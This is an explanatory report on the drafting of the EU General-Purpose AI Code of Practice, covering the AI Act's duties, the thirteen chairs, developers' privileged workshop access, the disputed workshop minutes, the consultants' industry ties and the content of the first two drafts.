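# Developers' influence on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

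## What the Code of Practice is and what signing it changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that describes how companies can meet the European Union's legal duties for general-purpose AI models. These models, which include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks and serve as components in many products. The duties come from the AI Act, an EU regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The companies that build the models were among those participants and also met separately with the experts. Critics and companies still disagree about how much the companies shaped the text.

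### The duties in the AI Act

Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished applications such as software that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers added separate rules for the underlying models later in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents*. These rules apply to developers, the companies that build models and place them on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act calls developers "providers".

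The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the text in force since July 2026, lists four duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. A developer must keep technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for works whose owners have reserved their rights against data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The first two duties do not apply to a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), unless the model carries systemic risk.

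The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean dangers specific to the most capable models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which covers risks that significantly affect the EU market, whether through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 gives developers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

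For now, the line between the two groups depends mainly on computing power. Regulators presume that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may place a model in the group on other grounds. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, report that the Code's drafters wanted the extra rules to cover 5 to 15 companies at any time, while about 33 models exceeded the threshold in July 2025. They treat this as a mismatch between intended and actual scope, but it is probably smaller than it appears, since one company can own several of the 33 models.

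### Why the detail went into a code

Phrases such as "state of the art", "adequate" and "sufficiently detailed" give developers little guidance. Article 55 does not specify how many evaluations are enough, which risks they should cover or whether outsiders should run them. According to Soder and Prović, lawmakers deliberately kept the wording broad because specific rules would soon have become outdated. In EU product law, the detail normally comes from harmonised standards, which are technical documents drawn up by European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. That work can take years, but the duties for general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025. A code of practice was the stopgap, and developers may rely on it only until a harmonised standard appears.

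The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that also enforces these rules, was responsible for organising the work. Under Article 56, a code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It should identify the type and nature of systemic risks at EU level, and set out procedures for assessing and managing them that are proportionate to the risks. Drafting the Code therefore meant deciding what counts as a systemic risk in practice.

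Under Article 56, the AI Office may also invite all developers, along with national authorities, to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and the rest of industry "may support the process". Developers thus had a place in the drafting from the start, and on paper a more prominent one than most of their critics. But under the article's next paragraph, a code should take due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including the people whom AI affects.

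The legal deadline for the Code was 2 May 2025, and the experts missed it by about ten weeks. The main dates are:

- 30 September 2024: kick-off meeting
- November 2024: first draft
- 19 December 2024: second draft
- 11 March 2025: third draft
- 10 July 2025: final text
- 2 August 2025: start of the developers' duties under the Act
- 2 August 2026: start of the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines

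Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For new models, the duties began 23 days after the Code's final text was published.

### The three chapters

The Code has three chapters, each with its own authors, and a company can sign them separately. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* assigns the Transparency and Copyright chapters to all developers because both chapters correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk.

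The Transparency chapter is the simplest. It contains one commitment, to draw up model documentation and keep it current, and provides a standard form for this. The open-source exemption in Article 53 also applies here. In the Copyright chapter, signatories (companies that have signed) commit to a copyright policy and five measures under it, including rules for the programs that collect training data from websites. This chapter has no open-source exemption. A company that follows the Copyright chapter can show that it has the policy the AI Act requires, but Soder and Prović point out that courts still decide whether it has complied with copyright law itself.

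The Safety and Security chapter concerns the fewest companies but is far longer than the other two. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, count 40 measures in the Code. Three are in the Transparency chapter and five in the Copyright chapter, which leaves 32 in Safety and Security.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists its ten commitments, and most of them follow the order in which a developer would carry them out. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a risk-management policy for all its models with systemic risk, and notifies the AI Office of it. For each model it then identifies the systemic risks and works out scenarios in which each could cause harm. It analyses every risk by gathering background information, running model evaluations, and modelling and estimating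 the risk, and it continues to monitor the model after release. The signatory compares the results with acceptance criteria that it has itself specified, and on that basis decides whether to go ahead with development, release or use. Before release it sends the AI Office a Model Report describing what it found and what safeguards it put in place. The other commitments concern safeguards in the model, cybersecurity, responsibilities inside the company, incident reports, and records of the whole process.

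Several of these commitments have limits that matter to particular companies. Small and medium-sized firms may send a less detailed Model Report. The cybersecurity commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### What changes when a company signs

Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories may point to the Code, while other developers must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of Article 53, for the Commission to assess. Both have the same legal duties under Articles 53 and 55. Fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, are for breaches of the Act rather than the Code.

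Signing the Code also gives a company weaker protection than following a harmonised standard would. A company that follows a standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators start by assuming it obeys the law on the points the standard covers. The Code carries no such presumption. Under its opening section, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Lawmakers confirmed this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026 and whose preamble describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The amendment also removed the Commission's power, which it had held throughout the drafting, to approve a code by a formal legal act and so give it general validity in the EU. Only an assessment of whether the Code is adequate remains. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state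 representatives, concluded in August 2025 that it is.

The practical advantages of signing are clearer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the AI Office focuses its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation. The Commission also promised that, in the first year after August 2025, if signatories did not implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of violating the Act.

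The suggested gap analysis shows how the Code can matter even to companies that reject it, because their own measures will tend to be judged against its text. Soder and Prović similarly write that the Code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. The Commission says the Code neither creates duties nor extends existing ones, which is correct as a description of its legal status. But a developer would be unwise to ignore the Code when deciding how much testing to pay for, so every large developer had a reason to care about the wording, whether or not it planned to sign.

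A company may sign only some of the Code's chapters, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the duties covered by the chapters it leaves out. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign at all. A signatory may also withdraw at any time. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years. If the text changes, the Commission has to seek signatories' consent again by inviting them to sign the new version.

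### Bargaining power and technical knowledge

A voluntary code is of little use if the companies it addresses don't sign it. If most large developers had refused, the AI Office would have had to examine a different compliance scheme for each of them, with a young staff that was still building expertise. Marcelin and Apraxine therefore described the signatures of all major developers as an important step in implementing the AI Act. On the day the final text came out, however, Euronews (2025) reported that it was unclear how many companies would sign.

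This gave developers bargaining power over the content. Even without a threat from any company, the experts and the Commission could work out that a measure several large developers found intolerable might keep them from signing. When Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, urged companies to sign, she called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Her remark shows that the Commission saw a need to persuade companies, but it is weak evidence of who shaped which parts of the Code, since it comes from an appeal for signatures and "stakeholders" can include rightsholders and civil society groups.

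The Commission also had leverage. The duties would apply on 2 August 2025 with or without the Code, and a company that didn't sign could expect closer scrutiny. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) attributes many companies' decision to sign, despite their protests, to the legal and reputational risks of refusing. If no adequate code was ready by that date, the Commission could also have written common rules itself, which would not have depended on anyone's signature. But those rules would have needed a formal procedure involving the member states, and by the spring of 2025 there was little time left for one.

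Developers' knowledge also gave them influence. Article 55 requires model evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and a handful of companies do much of the state-of-the-art evaluation of the most capable models in private. They have access to unreleased models and know what the tests cost. Soder and Prović expected the Code to give the AI Office its first view of how these companies manage risk, which implies that officials had no such view while the experts were writing it. The experts and many of the academics and safety organisations that commented also had technical knowledge, but they could not easily check a developer's claim that a particular measure was unworkable.

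Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the wide discretion the Act leaves to companies, together with industry involvement in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. This concern is plausible for general-purpose models too. But developers can also use inside knowledge to change the text by pointing out that a test does not measure what it should, which may improve the rule. Evidence that developers influenced a passage therefore does not establish whether they weakened it.

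### Three grades of influence

Claims that developers influenced the Code vary widely in strength, and much of the argument about the Code has not distinguished between them. Sorting them into three grades is useful.

The weakest is access, which means that a developer had an opportunity to put its case to the people writing the Code, through written comments, a working group or a closed meeting. A developer can have access and still get nothing it asked for. Access is usually the easiest to document. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a public page from March 2025, describes developers as the Code's "main addressees" and lists the workshops that the AI Office held for them.

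The next grade is a change that matches a request. Suppose a draft gives companies ten days to file a report, a developer asks for thirty, and the next draft has thirty. The two drafts and the request are enough to establish the match, but not why the number changed. Small firms or national governments may have asked for the same thing, or the experts may have decided that ten days went beyond what the AI Act allows.

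The strongest grade is for a change that a developer's request demonstrably caused. Proving this takes evidence of the drafters' reasons, such as meeting minutes, an explanatory note that links the change to the request, or an account from one of the experts. Such evidence is much rarer than a match between a request and a change, partly because the meetings most likely to produce it were closed. Its absence doesn't show that developers had no effect, because an expert who expects companies to reject a measure may never put it in a draft, leaving no change to find.

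## Who wrote the Code and who had access to them

The AI Office began recruiting participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. The European Commission invited developers, companies that build products on their models, other industry groups, civil society organisations, rightsholders and academics to register by 25 August. Independent experts could also apply to lead the drafting. A public consultation on the Code's topics opened at the same time and drew almost 430 submissions.

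### The 13 chairs

The AI Office chose 13 experts from the applicants, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs, though "the chairs" usually means all 13. In its announcement, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission said it had looked for expertise, independence, and a balance of countries and genders. It divided the experts among four working groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
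|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante Foundation), Alexander Peukert (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford University), Céline Castets-Renard (University of Ottawa) |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (University of Oxford), Alexander Zacherl (independent systems designer) |
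| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and Mila) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center, Berlin), Nitarshan Rajkumar (University of Cambridge) |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Stanford University) | Markus Anderljung (adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security), Anka Reuel (Stanford University) |

The nine experts in groups 2, 3 and 4 produced what became the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the 13 were academics. Ten came from EU countries, but at least seven worked outside the EU at the time, three of them at Stanford. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was the best known. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament, and Peukert and Castets-Renard are law professors who work on copyright.

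None of the published biographies lists a current job at a developer. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and then helped build the research team of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Rajkumar co-founded that institute. Groups 2 and 3 therefore each had someone who had worked in a government testing programme, so they probably depended less on companies to explain how such tests work.

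The chairs led the discussions and combined participants' comments into successive drafts, while the AI Office coordinated the meetings and documented their results. The chairs were formally responsible for the drafting, so anyone who wanted to change the text had to reach them.

### What any participant could do

The plenary, the full body of registered participants, held its first meeting online on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reported that developers and other participants already disagreed at that meeting. Participants could then join one or more of the working groups, which met online after each of the three drafts. Developers could do all of this and also had their own workshops.

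| Stage | Open to all participants | For developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Written consultation; kick-off plenary, 30 September 2024 | First workshop, 23 October |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Working groups, 18–21 November; plenary, 22 November; written comments | Second round of workshops |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Working groups, 13–17 January 2025; written comments by 15 January; plenary, 27 January | Third round, week of 20 January |
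| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Working groups, week of 17 March; plenary, 28 March; written comments by the end of March | Fourth round, week of 24 March |

Much of what is publicly known about how the working groups ran comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published on 30 April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory is a research and campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying in Brussels, and it carried out the investigation with LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims. By their account, a civil society organisation took these steps in each round:

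1. It applied for a speaking slot. The deadline could fall before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.
2. It submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, where other participants could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten questions with the most votes.
3. It attended the meeting online. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, but they could react to speakers with emojis.
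4. It sent written comments, for which the AI Office normally allowed two weeks.

The European Commission described the same meetings more favourably. Its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) says that participants in November gave verbal feedback, asked the chairs questions and answered the chairs' questions in polls. The two accounts are compatible if the verbal feedback came from people with speaking slots. Some form of ranking was hard to avoid with so many participants, but voting favours questions that many people share. A small organisation with a specialised objection to one measure would have had trouble getting it into the top ten.

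The timetable was tight for everyone. The first draft came out on a Thursday, and the working groups began discussing it the following Monday. Participants had four weeks, including Christmas and New Year, to comment on the second draft. The Commission had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February 2025, but it came out on 11 March, without warning to participants, according to the campaign groups. A large company can assign a policy team to follow such a process, while many civil society organisations had one or two people to follow all of it.

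Written comments were the only channel in which a participant could make a detailed argument without winning a vote or a slot. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft. Figures for the later drafts come from correspondence about a document request that Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying the drafting, made to the Commission through the website AsktheEU in December 2025. According to this correspondence, the Commission held about 229 general comment forms on the second draft and 158 on the third, as well as 150 and 107 forms, respectively, on the work of group 2, which dealt with risk assessment. The number of general comments fell by more than half between the first draft and the third. Some participants may have tired of the process, while others may have moved to the group 2 form.

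### What developers could do in addition

The Commission announced the developer workshops in its July 2024 call, before it had appointed any chairs. Developers would meet the chairs in every drafting round, as well as taking part in the plenary. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs led the discussion and asked developers questions, for instance about their consultation responses. Everyone spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

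This allowed a conversation that was hardly possible in the working groups. A developer could explain why it thought a proposed test would not work, and the chairs could challenge its reasoning. The discussion helped the chairs, who needed to know what developers already did and what they considered impossible. It also let developers find out which objections the chairs took seriously.

Developers had their first workshop three weeks before the first draft. By then, the other participants had taken part in the written consultation and the kick-off plenary, but their working groups did not meet until after the draft came out. The Commission said when it published the draft that the chairs had based it on the consultation and the workshop, according to a copy of the announcement in The Internet of Things' *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.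 Developers could therefore comment in person on what the Code should contain while the chairs were still deciding its structure. Such early comments may matter more than later ones, and they are harder to trace because there is no earlier draft to compare with the first one.

Other groups also had separate access. The chairs presented the first draft to national experts on the AI Board's steering group on 27 November 2024, to the full AI Board on 10 December and to a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December. Civil society organisations asked repeatedly for a workshop of their own and got one after the third draft, when the developers were in their fourth round. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, told the campaign groups that officials warned participants at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

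### The investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl

The two groups concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on and used them to weaken the Code. They relied on interviews with people involved in the drafting and on lobbying papers, several of them confidential. The papers include submissions by Microsoft and Google to EU governments, a paper by Meta attacking the second draft, and a document that the employers' federation BusinessEurope sent to a Swedish ministry.

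The interviewees quoted by name include van der Geest, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, and two officers of the European Writers' Council. The council confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that it took part. Other interviewees spoke anonymously. The groups quote no one from a developer and none of the chairs, and do not say how many interviews they held. They asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had received no reply by publication.

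The groups report that 15 US companies were invited to the workshops, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe this as nearly half of the total, which puts the number of invited organisations at a little over 30. Mistral AI from France and SiloAI from Finland were also on the list. The groups call the list of invitees a "reported list" and do not say that it came from the Commission. It records invitations rather than attendance, so it doesn't show how many of the 15 came to any given workshop or how much they said.

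Interviews like these are good evidence for what participants experienced directly, such as whether they could unmute themselves and when they received a draft. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the Secretary General of the European Writers' Council, said she asked for a full list of individual participants, did not get it, and wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. She is named, and hundreds of others could have contradicted these details. The claim that the AI Office sometimes avoided controversial questions is weaker because it rests on unnamed sources.

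Civil society participants were not in the developer workshops and can't establish what companies said there, how the chairs responded, or why the chairs changed a passage. Two campaign groups selected the interviewees, and people who were content with the process had less reason to talk to those groups. The lobbying papers are better evidence of developers' influence on the text, because they contain requests in the developers' own words, which anyone can compare with the next draft.

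Other critics support parts of the account. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, write that developers had "a special seat at the table" from the start. They also object to private meetings between the Commission and US companies in the last months. Torchio and Goodger (2025) are less critical in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels. Experts from the working groups told them that transparency had been adequate at first and declined only around the time of the third draft, and they conclude that the Commission mostly managed the drafting skilfully. Their brief is not a fully independent check, since they thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, the organisations of two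 people whom the campaign groups had interviewed.

### The missing minutes

The investigation's most specific accusation is that the AI Office broke a promise to share the minutes of the developer workshops. According to the groups' sources, participants never received them. The minutes were supposed to compensate for holding the workshops in private. Without them, other participants could not know which arguments the chairs had heard, and so could not answer those arguments.

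In July 2024 the Commission said that the AI Office would provide transparency, for example by making minutes available to all plenary participants. It repeated the commitment on 11 October, this time for "high-level" minutes. On 19 December, eight weeks after the first workshop, it wrote that minutes "were taken and will be shared", so it evidently had not finished distributing them, although the second draft was already out. By 29 March 2025, the Commission's page about the process no longer mentioned minutes, only that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency into these discussions".

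Carvalho's later request for documents showed that the Commission held five sets of workshop minutes, though the correspondence does not identify the workshops. The Commission had already said that minutes existed, so their existence does not affect the accusation. There is still no evidence that the AI Office sent them to participants during the drafting.

The accusation is plausible but unproven. The Commission's statements are consistent with it, and the disappearance of the word "minutes" from the Commission's page slightly supports it. If the AI Office did distribute the minutes, it could refute the accusation by showing the message it attached them to.

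The Commission has since shown that it can publish such records quickly. In November 2025 it began work on another code, on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) includes public downloads of the minutes of three meetings and a list of participants. Companies may have had less reason to expect confidentiality at those meetings than in a developer workshop, because civil society also took part. But the minutes promised in 2024 were meant to be high-level, and under the Chatham House rule they would not have had to name any speaker.

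### Google's complaint and the Commission's reply

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Google was right about the numbers, since the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations and only about one in twelve was on the reported list for the workshops. Rightsholders or civil society could easily outvote developers in a working group where votes decided which questions the chairs heard.

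The campaign groups call this a superficial reading, because the few developers had far more direct contact with the chairs than the many other organisations did. Each side counted something different. The number of participants mattered in the working groups, where they competed for attention, but it mattered much less in a workshop that most of them couldn't enter. Google could also make its complaint to the Commission in private, and it had access to the workshops as well as every channel open to the others. US companies evidently thought these channels were worth using. An AI Office official told Euronews that the companies were "very proactive" in the drafting, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* reported in 2025.

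Farrell gave the campaign groups a more sympathetic explanation. He said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the Commission included civil society, although the AI Act did not require this, and gave developers direct access. This explanation has some merit, because the AI Office could have drawn up the Code with only developers and national authorities. A process with a thousand participants and three rounds of public drafts was considerably more open than that. But Article 56 does not oblige the AI Office to invite developers either, and there is no public evidence that anyone negotiated such an exchange. Farrell's remark describes the result better than it explains how the Commission reached it. It also doesn't explain why the Commission could not have held an early workshop for civil society as well.

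The Commission rejected the criticism after the investigation appeared. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which had offered developers the workshops in addition to the plenary. The chairs also treated the workshops as a separate channel in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), where they asked for feedback through a survey, in working group meetings and in the developer workshops. Regnier may have meant that the survey and the working groups were open to everyone on equal terms, which is true.

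His use of "favouring" was easier to defend if he meant that the chairs did not give developers' arguments extra weight, because nobody outside the workshops has shown that they did.

### The consultants behind the AI Office

The AI Office also hired outside consultants, which led to a second dispute. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, reported on 2 July that they would manage the drafting process. The contract, awarded under an existing framework agreement with the Commission, went to a group led by the French consultancy Wavestone. The other members were the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

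According to an earlier press report, Wavestone had no general-purpose AI developers among its clients. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found other kinds of ties to developers. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help bring its Copilot assistant into French companies, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Wavestone had also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, and in return could join CEPS's task forces and comment on its research priorities.

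Some of these ties could matter more than others. Wavestone and Accenture earn money when other companies adopt AI products, so they have a commercial interest in how much the rules hold back adoption. CEPS is a think tank, and fees of this size from one company are unlikely to decide its position on a technical text, though five such members together might have more influence. The groups did not accuse any of the 13 chairs of a conflict of interest.

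How serious the problem was also depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told the groups that the consultants managed contacts with participants, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. These are largely administrative tasks, although someone who collects questions can affect which ones the chairs hear. The insiders also said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. This work is more sensitive because the chairs can't have read all 354 submissions on the first draft closely in the roughly five weeks before the second, and a summary could accidentally omit an argument. There is no public evidence that any summary was slanted.

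Wavestone would not describe its tasks to the groups, citing its customers' privacy. Intellera and CEPS did not reply. According to Carvalho's correspondence, the Commission holds about eight documents on the contract, including progress reports and a final report. These documents should be a better guide to the consultants' work than insiders' recollections.

EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect how impartially it does the work. The Commission had also asked bidders to state any conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the groups that the Commission has wide discretion here and that ties to an industry don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. He thought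 it was important to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

The groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, because the Commission had not responded to their concerns, as Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported on 3 June. Their complaint, due to be filed the next day, argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Kroet also notes that the Ombudsman had already warned the Commission in 2020 about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned. This was probably the case of BlackRock, an investment company the Commission had hired for a study on banking regulation. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not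 adequately considered conflicts of interest, according to Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*.

The outcome of the 2025 complaint about the consultants' contract is unclear, and no decision seems to have been publicized. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, named in spring 2026. None is about the consultants' contract. One concerns the Code, but it began with a complaint from a member of the European Parliament about the reporting of energy consumption. Anjinho's office may have rejected or closed the 2025 complaint by then, or may have classed it as a procurement case rather than one about AI.

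## The first two drafts, November and December 2024

The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after they started work. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) runs to 36 pages, and the chairs called it "light in detail". They had little time and wanted broad agreement on the structure before settling the specifics. The draft's 22 measures show what the chairs had in mind before participants had seen any text, which makes them a natural baseline for judging whether the Code later became weaker. But many of the measures are too vague for a close comparison, and on some points the second draft, published on 19 December, is a better baseline.

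### Principles and open questions

The chairs set themselves six principles. Measures should be in line with EU values, follow the AI Act and international approaches, be proportionate to the risks, keep up with the technology, take account of a company's size, and help the field of AI safety to grow. The international approaches they drew on included the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

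Proportionality had the most practical consequences. Measures had to be suitable and necessary for their purpose, and not excessively burdensome. The chairs therefore planned stricter measures for severe or uncertain risks, and suggested "if-then" requirements as one way to do this. Under such a requirement, a developer whose model had a certain capability would need specific safeguards, with indicators to guide how it put them in place. For example, a developer whose model could not help anyone build a weapon would not need safeguards against that use.

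Small and medium-sized firms were to have simpler ways to comply, and two of the copyright measures did not apply to them. The chairs also assumed that only a few models would carry systemic risk. They wrote that if the number grew, they might have to add tiers so that the heaviest duties fell on the most dangerous models.

In boxes throughout the draft, the chairs asked what makes a risk systemic, how to define tiers of severity, who counts as an appropriate outside evaluator, and how a developer can monitor a model whose weights anyone can download. They also asked when external evaluation before release would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and how burdensome it would be for companies to publish their safety reports. Developers later objected on these last two points, but the chairs evidently already had doubts of their own when they wrote the draft.

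### The six systemic risks

Signatories would have had to treat six risks as systemic:

- **Cyber offence:** models that find or exploit weaknesses in software.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** models that help someone to develop, acquire or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** an inability to control powerful autonomous models.
- **Automated AI research:** the use of models to develop AI, which could speed up progress unpredictably.
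- **Persuasion and manipulation:** large-scale manipulation or disinformation that endangers democratic values and human rights, for example in elections.
- **Large-scale discrimination:** "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies."

Below the list, the chairs added that signatories "may identify further systemic risks". Their examples included major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements, surveillance, and harm to the environment or the economy. They had not decided what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and asked participants for their views.

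The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected that the chairs had put discrimination last in the list and defined it narrowly (CDT, 2024). It also complained that the draft did not address privacy or sexually abusive content. This was slightly unfair, since the chairs had mentioned both, but they had not included either among the risks that a developer had to assess.

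### The safety duties in the first draft

The central duty was to write a Safety and Security Framework. In it, a developer would explain how its model could lead to each risk and which warning signs it would look for. It would sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, including at least one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. It would also give its best estimate of when it would build a model that triggered the warning signs. These forecasts would give the AI Office some notice and make it harder for a company to claim surprise later.

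Developers would test models during training, for example whenever the effective computing power had grown fourfold, and at least every six months after release. They would record the results in a Safety and Security Report, later renamed the Model Report, which would be the basis for deciding whether to continue. The Framework had to state when the company would stop developing a model or withdraw it, but this requirement left room for the company to describe how it might still go ahead, for instance by presenting a cost-benefit analysis.

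Several duties would have opened these decisions to outsiders:

- **External evaluation:** the developer would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators, and enable more of it afterwards.
- **Reports to the AI Office:** the AI Office would receive each safety report before the decision it concerned.
- **Serious incidents:** the developer would report these, along with near misses.
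- **Whistleblower protection:** the company would set up reporting channels, protect those who used them, and tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints once one existed.
- **Public transparency:** the developer would publish its Framework and its safety reports, but could remove passages that would increase systemic risk or reveal sensitive commercial information without enough benefit to society.

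Most of these duties lacked numbers and deadlines. If a developer and the AI Office had disagreed about what "sufficient" testing was, the text would have been little help in settling the dispute.

### The comments on the first draft

Participants could respond until noon on 28 November. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked them to rate their satisfaction with the draft on a five-point scale and let them add up to 2,000 characters on the text as a whole. Comments on particular measures went in the relevant sections. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

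The chairs also heard from participants in the working groups and from developers in their workshops. Some comments are public. Hugging Face, for example, which hosts openly released models and was reportedly on the list for the workshops, welcomed the draft in its post *EU AI Act* (2024) as an important step towards transparency and safe deployment.

The second draft came out three weeks after the deadline. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs explained that in so short a time they had mainly clarified the text, added detail and refined their approach to proportionality. They warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not reached it yet. They also added a seventh principle, that the Code should recognise a less burdensome method if a developer could show it was at least as safe.

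### What became more detailed

The chairs reorganised the text into 21 commitments, most of which contain measures. Many measures also have key performance indicators, which are yardsticks for checking whether a company has done what it promised. The first draft had almost none, while the second had more than 60. The chairs called them preliminary, but some would have reached far into a company's budget:

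| Subject | Proposed target |
|---|---|
| Model evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art | 80% |
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that have been reproduced | 50% |
| Engineering hours spent on bringing out a model's hidden capabilities, for evaluations at the highest risk tiers, compared with the largest internal project unrelated to safety | 75% |
| Share of research staff hours spent on exploratory safety research (larger companies) | 10% |

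Targets like these would have made compliance easier to check, but a company can meet a quota of staff hours without learning much about its model. The 75% target would also have tied the cost of safety testing to the size of an unrelated project.

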